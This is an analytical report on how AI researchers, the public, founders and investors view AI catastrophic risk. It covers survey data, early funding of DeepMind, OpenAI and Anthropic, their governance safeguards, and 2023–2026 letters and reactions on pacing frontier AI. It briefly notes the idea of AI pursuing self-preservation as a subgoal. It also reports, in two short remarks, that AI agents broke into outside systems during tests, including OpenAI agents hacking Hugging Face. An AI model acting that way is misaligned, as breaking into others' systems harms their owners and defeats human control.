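Surveys of self-selected audiences can give even stranger results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent for existential risk from AI before it began. The organisers adapted AI Impacts' question and added the word "unimpeded", which may have led some people to imagine AI development without any safeguards.

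### Safety researchers, academics and company staff

If financial interests drive opinion, researchers at companies should worry less about catastrophic risk than academics do, or at least admit to less worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) allows a rough comparison. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that funded the work.

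Field's respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last column below shows the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.19 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 1.13 |
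| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.32 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 1.18 |

In this sample, what people worked on predicted their views much better than whether they worked for a company. When asked whether the risks are overstated, academics and industry staff differed by only 0.3 points, a quarter of the typical spread among individuals. Safety researchers differed from academics by 1.7 points, almost six times as much. Industry staff were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

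However, the averages probably represent only 7 safety researchers and 14 industry staff, since they are all multiples of one-seventh and one-fourteenth respectively. With so few respondents, the difference between academics and industry staff could easily be due to chance. Field didn't report how much equity anyone held, so the results can't show whether people with more valuable shares are more opposed to regulation.

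Overall, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that these risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they take the danger seriously but think that Hinton or Tallinn exaggerates it.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21 percent of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Some people may also have learned the term because they were already worried.

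Field also had each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None changed opinions much. The result gives little support to the idea that better explanations would end the disagreement, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowledge would persuade people.

### How fast researchers and the public want AI to develop

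In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent a slower one. The share choosing a much slower pace had grown from 5 to 9 percent. Seventy-two percent of respondents wanted more research on AI safety.

A newer but much smaller poll suggests that researchers have become more cautious. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and that almost 40 percent wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. About 64 percent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect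 to be good.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same poll and reports that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 researchers at random, the figures could be wrong by 10 percentage points either way.

The American public looks more eager to slow AI development. The table compares the AI Impacts result with three polls from September 2026. Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reports the AP-NORC poll, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Kommersant's *Politico* reports the third, which Politico commissioned from the polling firm Public First (not the political network of that name).

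| Survey | Who answered | For less speed | For the current pace or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | 34% prefer a slower pace | 29% prefer the current pace, 34% a faster one |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 27% say the pace is right, 8% want it faster |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | 55% say slowing down would be good | 13% say it would be bad |
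| Politico, September 2026 | About 2,100 US adults | 48% want a pause | 31% want to continue |

Part of this difference probably comes from timing. The public polls took place just after Coxon's resignation and AI executives' calls for a slowdown, almost two years after the researchers answered. The Cybernews poll, taken a few weeks after the public polls, gave similar results to them.

According to Portfolio, a 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Researchers who want to slow AI development may therefore hope to reach its benefits safely, while part of the public may not expect to receive them.

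The wording of Politico's question helps explain why its result is the lowest of the three public ones. Respondents had to choose between pausing because AI is already good enough and continuing for the sake of "significant benefits", according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. That reminds people of the benefits they would give up by pausing. The same poll covered five other Western countries, and support for a pause ranged only from about 45 to 51 percent, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44 percent wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted to continue.

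A specific proposal drew more support. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. The higher support may partly reflect differences between likely voters and adults in general, but a pause that ends once rules exist may also sound more reasonable than one with no stated end.

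### Founders and venture capitalists

The 2017 survey of technology founders is the best evidence on the business side. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) argued in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* that people who grow rich in different industries can have different politics. Malhotra explained in Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* that they started from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups and their investors, to find founders.

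Wealthy founders held a combination of views that fits neither American party, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview with Broockman and Malhotra. They were more liberal than all but the most committed progressives on trade, taxation and social issues, but more conservative than most Republicans on regulation. They favoured redistribution even though they would pay for much of it.

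Broockman and colleagues compared the founders with other wealthy people. If the founders disliked regulation only because they were rich, other rich people should have the same mix of views, but they rarely do. Greed is also a poor explanation, because it would lead founders to oppose higher taxes too. Broockman and colleagues think founders share underlying values, or predispositions, that partly explain their politics.

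This is some evidence that founders' views come from their beliefs more than their incentives, though founders could also have a business reason to prefer taxes to regulation. A tax on a successful founder's income takes money after the company has grown, while regulation can slow the company down before it has earned anything. Someone with these views might support taxing AI profits to help displaced workers but oppose a law requiring safety tests before release.

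Founders usually have most of their wealth in one company, so they are an imperfect stand-in for venture capitalists. The survey covered technology entrepreneurs in general, few of whom were building AI in 2017. Regulation of ordinary business is also very different from rules meant to prevent mass death. Broockman said in PsyPost's *Tech entrepreneurs don't fit the profile of libertarians* (2018) that researchers still know little about what wealthy people in other industries think.

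A 2026 survey questioned venture capitalists directly, but about "responsible AI", a much vaguer topic than binding rules for frontier AI. Reframe Venture, the Project Liberty Institute and the Omidyar Network presented the results in March at a summit for venture funds and their limited partners. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that over 90 percent of respondents saw major investment opportunities in AI infrastructure designed for responsible use, such as tools for governance and assurance.

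All three organisations promote responsible technology, so investors who already supported it may have been more willing to take part. Investors can also see a business opportunity without wanting regulation. An investor in a company that audits AI models might welcome a law requiring audits, while an investor in the companies that would have to buy the audits might not.

The survey suggests that limited partners have begun to ask about responsible AI. About half of the venture capitalists expected the subject to come up when they next raised money, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, which adds that limited partners in the United States ask directly how funds manage AI risk. This seems to conflict with the claim in Institutional Investor that limited partners almost never ask whether anyone checked an AI company's safety practices. Both could be true if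 limited partners ask about a fund's general policy and leave checks on individual companies to the general partners.

Without a comparable survey of investors, nobody can measure the gap between them and researchers, but researchers also disagree widely among themselves. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 49 percent of respondents put the risk below 10 percent and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. There is about a one in four chance that two respondents picked at random would include one from each group, with estimates at least 15 points apart. By comparison, even if the typical venture capitalist put the risk at zero, that would be only 10 points below the researchers' median.

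### From a risk estimate to a view of a bill

We can't tell from someone's risk estimate how they would vote on a bill. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, but only 34 percent preferred a slower pace. So at least about a third of those who put the risk that high did not want to slow down. In Politico's poll, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but 48 percent wanted a pause.

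Risk estimates are hard to compare because they may already assume a policy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that estimates depend heavily on how people expect institutions to respond. Klainerman gives two examples. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent without specifying a period. These numbers don't show which of them is more worried.

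Suppose a researcher thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 40 percent without regulation and 5 percent with it, and is 90 percent sure that regulation will come. She would tell a pollster that the risk is 8.5 percent. A colleague who thinks the risk is 8.5 percent whatever governments do would give the same answer. She has a strong reason to support a good bill, because she believes it would lower the risk by 35 points, while he would expect it to make no difference to the risk.

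People who agree on the danger can also disagree about a bill's costs or the regulator. In a more useful survey, researchers and investors would read the same bill, estimate how much it would lower the risk and what it would cost, and say whether they support it. They would also report how much of their wealth depends on AI companies.

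## Funding records: early alliances between investors and safety researchers

Before they fought over laws, investors and safety researchers founded companies together. People who feared what AI might become provided some of the first money for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside ordinary investors. The researchers needed staff and, above all, computing power. Their backers got shares, a say in how the technology would be built, or both.

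### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build general-purpose AI, which few people then thought possible. Larry Wasserman, a Carnegie Mellon professor, wrote in 2012 that the plan had sounded crazy to him until Legg listed the billionaires who had invested, according to a TechCrunch article that Ciencia en Canoa reposted.

One of those billionaires was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. His venture firm, Founders Fund, owned about 27 percent of DeepMind when Google bought it for around $600 million in January 2014, compared with 21 percent for Hassabis, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Jaan Tallinn wrote in a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund skipped the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent. If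 every share sold for the same price, Founders Fund received about $164 million and Tallinn's fund about $6 million.

Tallinn invested in DeepMind to displace investors who cared less about safety, and he also advised the company. But his 1 percent stake was too small to block decisions, and the sale to Google ended any influence his shares gave him. Elon Musk, another early DeepMind investor, soon tried other ways to influence how AI developed.

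### Musk's gift and the pledges to OpenAI

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Many leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million to fund this research and said he agreed with the researchers, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015).

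The institute chose 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control. It also set aside $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge (Oxford Martin School, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*). Open Philanthropy also contributed money. Musk received no shares in return for his gift. Most of it was meant for technical research, according to CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, which he already advised.

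OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so its backers received no shares either. In their announcement, Brockman and Sutskever named Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman, Brockman himself, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services among the donors. The donors had committed $1 billion in total, though OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Musk and Altman became co-chairs, which gave them more say than most charity donors get.

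Yoshua Bengio was one of OpenAI's advisers. He later supported SB 1047, while Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future. Both could support OpenAI in 2015 because they did not yet have to agree on a law, and because the laboratory was a nonprofit that promised not to pursue profit.

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That is less than 4 percent of the announced $1 billion. He stopped donating directly in 2017, and OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

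### Anthropic's first rounds

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and took investors' money from the start. In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer and understand. Dario Amodei said the investors supported this mission and that the company would focus on research in the near term.

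Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, which raised $580 million. Tallinn invested again, joined by Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of Bankman-Fried's executives, according to a history of the company on the EA Forum. Bankman-Fried was also a leading donor to effective altruism until his companies collapsed, and he is now serving 25 years for fraud.

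These investors were unusually sympathetic to safety research, but Anthropic soon needed far more money than they had provided. Its contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $194 million a day, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). These payments are part of roughly $900 billion in longer commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. The 2021 round would cover about fifteen hours of the payments due in those twelve months, and the two rounds together would cover less than four days.

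Anthropic turned to technology companies and then to the stock market. Amazon now owns 14.6 percent of its shares and Google 13.4 percent. Anthropic expects to net about $117 billion from its stock-market listing and a private share sale in November 2026. A laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier can't rely on a few rich people who share its fears. The more outside money it takes, the more it needs some way to keep investors from changing its purpose.

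### How OpenAI and Anthropic limited their investors

OpenAI's first measure was to cap each investor's return at a fixed multiple of the original stake, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. With a cap of 100 times, for example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The hypothetical venture fund described earlier needed 53 times its money from its best company, and even this cap would have allowed that. A cap therefore does little to slow a company down before it succeeds, and mainly affects who gets the money if AI turns out to be worth trillions.

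OpenAI also kept its nonprofit in control, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, and argued that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 had made it remove the cap. In May 2026 a jury found after two hours of deliberation that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The jurors didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. OpenAI's lawyers had also argued that Musk's gifts weren't specific enough to create a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a particular purpose, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The court didn't settle that argument, but a donor who wants to hold a laboratory to its mission would be wise to put the conditions in writing.

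OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap but kept nonprofit control, at least formally. The OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26 percent plus rights to more shares. The whole holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making the foundation the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

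The foundation is supposed to put humanity ahead of profit, but a rule that lowered OpenAI's value by 2 percent would cost the foundation more than $3 billion. Its financial interest in a safety law is therefore much like any other large shareholder's, and only its mission gives it a reason to accept rules that other shareholders would reject.

Anthropic relies on its legal form and on a separate trust. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public mission and the people it affects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. In his view, Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation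 could have considered more than the price.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make directors take this duty seriously. It owns one share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold another special share, with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. Buyers of publicly traded shares divide the other 49.9 percent, and Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote on these matters.

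Investors therefore have little formal power over Anthropic. The trust's power over the founders is less clear. Zinner counts four of the board's seven seats as the trust's, but according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust fills only three seats alone. The founders fill another three through their majority of the general vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

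Because the trust can elect most of Anthropic's board, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust was meant to hold the founders to their mission, but its power over the board has made it easier for one of them to help veto the director who could break a tie.

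The trust also can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, only the directors it elects, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Trustees choose their own successors, and one of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the trust works because its governing documents are not public, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*.

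Suppliers can still make demands by contract. Google has offered Anthropic financing on certain conditions, and other agreements determine what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. A supplier without a vote could put pressure on a company that owes it billions, though Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has done so.

Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, thinks the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic warns shareholders that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. This warning at least makes it harder for them to claim later that they expected only profit.

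### Who pays for risk work now

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the best-known philanthropic funder of catastrophic-risk work. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that it might grow a lot and wanted to spend faster.

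Much larger sums could come from AI companies and the people they have made rich. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme that lets them pledge shares to charity. For each share pledged, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if the employee is newer. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives estimates for the staff, the founders and a new company fund. The figures for the OpenAI Foundation come from *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026).

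| Source of money | Sum | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | More than $8 billion since 2014 | It went to several causes, including AI safety |
| Jaan Tallinn | About $170 million | He gave it to AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion in commitments over eight months of 2026 | The foundation has paid out several hundred million dollars |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion in shares | Anthropic has set no timetable for giving it away |
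| Anthropic employees | $23 billion in pledged shares, plus $53 billion from the company | Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion in shares | They can withdraw their pledges |

Only Tallinn's row consists entirely of AI safety money. The large figures below it are mostly promises, calculated at slightly different share prices, and nobody knows how much will go to catastrophic-risk work. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities include disease research as well as the dangers of AI. In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.02 percent of its assets at the end of that year.

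Anthropic's more specific pledges are also a reason to be cautious about predicting a boom in safety funding. It has pledged $200 million to deal with AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to place early-career workers at nonprofits and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. These pledges total $400 million, and none of that money is for preventing a catastrophe. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are political spending, which the Public Benefit Fund is not allowed to do.

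Companies also employ safety researchers, and several governments run institutes that test frontier models. Company spending on safety is especially hard to measure. A safety team may spend more on computing power than on salaries, and the same work may make a product more reliable and a catastrophe less likely. It would be reasonable for a company to count all of this as safety spending and for a critic to count much less.

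Philanthropy that consists of AI shares creates a conflict of interest. Canelakes estimates that the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match total about $144 billion. If a strict law cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth, they would lose about $14 billion in value. A nonprofit that expects some of the money may hesitate to campaign for such a law, even if no donor asks it to stay quiet.

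In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. But the nonprofit will still have more to give away if the shares rise in value.

### Did donors create the concern about risk?

People were warning about AI before there were any AI safety donors, which counts against some critics' belief that wealthy donors manufactured the fear of AI by paying people to worry about it. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

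The open letter of January 2015 is better evidence that AI researchers in general were worried than warnings from two famous mathematicians, because many leading researchers signed it before Musk announced his gift. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* also places Musk's donation after the conference, and the invitation for researchers to apply for grants after the donation.

Tallinn's involvement makes the letter less conclusive, because he was a rich donor who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute before it brought the researchers together. The letter's call for robust and beneficial AI was also mild enough that someone who thought human extinction very unlikely could sign it. The letter shows that prominent researchers thought safety worth studying before Musk paid for it, but not how many of them feared a catastrophe.

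Later evidence also counts against the idea that researchers worried about AI risk because donors paid them to. Google, Geoffrey Hinton's former employer, had no obvious reason to pay him to make people afraid of its products. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had thought little about the subject were as worried as the rest. Few of them could have depended on safety research grants, though donors may have influenced them indirectly by making the subject respectable.

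In 2015, the field was apparently small enough that a few donors could largely decide how many people worked on catastrophic risk and which version of the problem they studied. A grant from Musk and Open Philanthropy was expected to make Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human machines, according to University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). The institute received only a share of the £1 million grant. Defenders of the donors sometimes reply that funding simply followed belief. This fits Musk well, since his 2014 warning came before his gift, but it understates how the money then affected the field.

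Money also affected what people found believable. Wasserman took DeepMind's goal more seriously because billionaires had funded it, though he may have been half joking. He was writing about whether anyone could build a thinking machine, not whether it would be dangerous. But people who think such a machine is impossible have little reason to fear it, so investment in AI can make the risk seem more real even if the investors never mention the danger.

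Donors who worried about AI also funded its development. Musk, for example, gave OpenAI almost four times as much as he gave the Future of Life Institute.

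## Public statements: the arguments and how well they hold

By 2023 some of the people who had built and funded AI companies together were signing public letters about the danger of AI, while other investors published essays dismissing it. These texts are better evidence of what people will say in public than of what they privately believe, because organisers word letters so that many people can accept them, and signatories have employers and shareholders to think about.

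### What people signed in 2023 and 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Bengio, Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. That May, all three lab heads signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no particular measure.

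"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of AI companies, followed in July 2026. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

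| Statement | What it asks for | Who signed or wrote it | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training the most powerful models | Researchers, executives and the public | At least Musk and Tallinn |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for the risk, but no specific measure | Scientists, public figures and the heads of three leading laboratories | At least Moskovitz and Tallinn |
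| Andreessen's essays, June and October 2023 | Faster development with fewer limits | Marc Andreessen | The author |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools for slowing development later | 1,134 employees of AI companies at its launch | No investment firms, but several founders with large stakes |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | Slower development now | Dario Amodei | The author, as a founder |

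Anyone could sign the pause letter online, so counting all the investors who signed would mean little. The July 2026 letter was open only to employees, which excluded venture firms, but some signers still had a lot of money at stake, including Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders.

The letters that demanded less attracted more powerful signatories. Three letters are too few to establish a rule, especially as AI changed so much between them, but the organisers of the July letter clearly had this pattern in mind when they worded it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, complained that its phrase about "emerging risks" is ambiguous. An ordinary reader may think of models that break into other companies' computers, while a signatory may mean machines that wipe out humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the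 blogger thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but defends it because it let people sign without endorsing any one view of the danger.

The signatories hold very different views. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list, lists Marcus Williams of OpenAI, whose reported estimate of the extinction risk without regulation is 70 percent. It also lists Dean Ball, who expects a central government regulator to do its job badly and has since joined OpenAI. Ball said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee weeks before he publicly resigned.

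Of the 1,134 people who had signed by the end of the first day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter withheld their names, so signing even this mild request seemed risky to some of them. According to a count that thezvi quotes, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google's AI operations. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and presumably include many sales and other non-technical staff. People who didn't sign weren't necessarily opposed, since many may never have considered it.

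Amodei's statements became much stronger within seven weeks. In July he signed a letter requesting tools that might be useful one day. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down now. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He may have changed his mind over the summer, or he may already have held stronger views in July than the letter expressed.

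Andreessen's essay of June 2023 called for much faster AI development and described fears about AI as an "irrational" moral panic (Gordon, 2023, *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*). In a manifesto that October, he wrote that people would die if AI were slowed down, and compared this to murder. Amodei doesn't dispute that delay can lead to deaths. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. The two men disagree about how much a delay would improve safety.

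In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. Supporters of a slowdown, who in 2023 had mostly cited predictions, could now cite a real event.

### How investors replied to Amodei

Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly supported Amodei's essay. Investors were more divided. David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, said that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow their own work if their unreleased models were truly dangerous. "You guys are the frontier," he told them, according to Asianet Newsable. He objected to their asking for regulation as well. Making their preferred rules the price of a slowdown would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system", he said in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

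Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash, was more hostile. He called the proposal self-serving, arguing that "competition is coming up fast" and that a slowdown would help the companies already ahead. He also suspected that talk of danger was "hype & puffery" that helped companies about to sell shares.

Satya Nadella supported "deliberate pacing" and independent auditors. He also wanted both closed and open models to thrive, and said every company should be able to build its own knowledge into models it controls, without depending on a single provider. Microsoft, which now also develops its own models, would probably do well in such a market. Nadella's reply is another case of an investor favoring policy that suits his business, though that alone doesn't make the policy bad.

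Gavin Baker, another investor, thought outside evaluators could limit AI companies' future liability. An investor who doesn't fear a catastrophe could support such evaluators for that reason. Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, shared Sacks's scepticism about the wider safety argument. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla said only that AI could do both good and harm.

Neither Asianet Newsable nor The Indian Express includes a reply from Andreessen Horowitz in its round-up of reactions. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (July 2024) called bad government policy the number one threat to technology start-ups. But that essay was written for a different dispute, so it doesn't establish whether the firm would object to a slowdown that applied only to the largest laboratories.

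### The arguments as premises and conclusions

Investors who oppose regulation mostly rely on four arguments, while researchers who support it mostly rely on one. Each argument depends on more than one premise, and people often defend only the premise that is easiest to defend.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rules entrench incumbents | Large companies can bear the cost of rules more easily than challengers can. They also have more influence over what the rules say. | Rules will protect them from competition. |
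| Rules harm start-ups and open weights | Start-ups can't afford to comply, and many rely on open models. Developers can't control those models after releasing them. | Rules will leave start-ups poorer and with fewer models to use. |
| A slowdown helps China | China will not slow down. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk of moving fast. | The United States should not slow down. |
| The risk is speculative | Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe. Rules have definite costs now. | Governments should wait for better evidence. |
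| Competition makes companies reckless | A catastrophe would mostly harm people who neither own nor sell AI. A company that slows down alone will fall behind. | Governments should bind every frontier company. |

### Rules and incumbents

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. In response to Amodei, he called the companies seeking permission to coordinate "a cartel by any other name". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* similarly argues that only rich, established companies could meet the rules. Stigler's theory of regulatory capture is a reason to be suspicious, but it isn't enough to establish who would gain from a particular rule.

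The effect of a speed limit depends on who has to obey it. Suppose a leading company is 6 points ahead of a challenger on some scale of AI ability, and both gain 12 points a year, so the challenger is six months behind. If a rule halves only the leader's speed, the challenger catches up in a year, and Burry's objection is wrong. If the rule halves both companies' speed, his objection is correct, because the gap is still 6 points but the challenger is now a year behind.

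Amodei wants regulation to cover all American frontier companies. A challenger could then move at full speed until it reached the frontier, so the leaders would lose some of their advantage. Once there, it would have to pay for the same safeguards as the leaders, which may be expensive. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That is about 0.3 percent of what Anthropic must pay under its contracts in the year after September 2026, but it equals the entire value of the hypothetical start-up described earlier.

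The request for relief from antitrust law is harder to defend. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit competition, and the public can't easily tell a safety agreement from a cartel. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before acting.

The best answer to Gomez is for governments to set the limits, with evaluators whom the companies don't choose or pay. Rivals would then not need to agree in private, although large companies could still influence governments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents hacked, shares the worry about concentrated power, but he asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme. He said that a few laboratories wouldn't solve AI safety behind closed doors.

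### Start-ups and open weights

The argument that regulation hurts start-ups is weakest when it concerns their own compliance costs, because a rule can exempt small developers, as SB 53 largely does. Andreessen and Horowitz would need to show either that the exemption won't last or that start-ups would still bear costs indirectly.

One such route is through suppliers. Many start-ups build products on models from OpenAI or Anthropic and count on those models improving. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported that the two companies' pledges to slow down had unsettled some of these customers. Exempting the start-ups from the rule would not help them, because their suppliers would still be delayed. But a slowdown could help some start-ups, because a supplier's next model could make their products obsolete.

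The investors have a stronger case on open weights, because exempting small developers does not solve the problem that nobody can recall released copies. If a law makes developers responsible for those copies, the simplest way to comply is to stop releasing weights. Start-ups would then depend more on the few companies that sell access to closed models.

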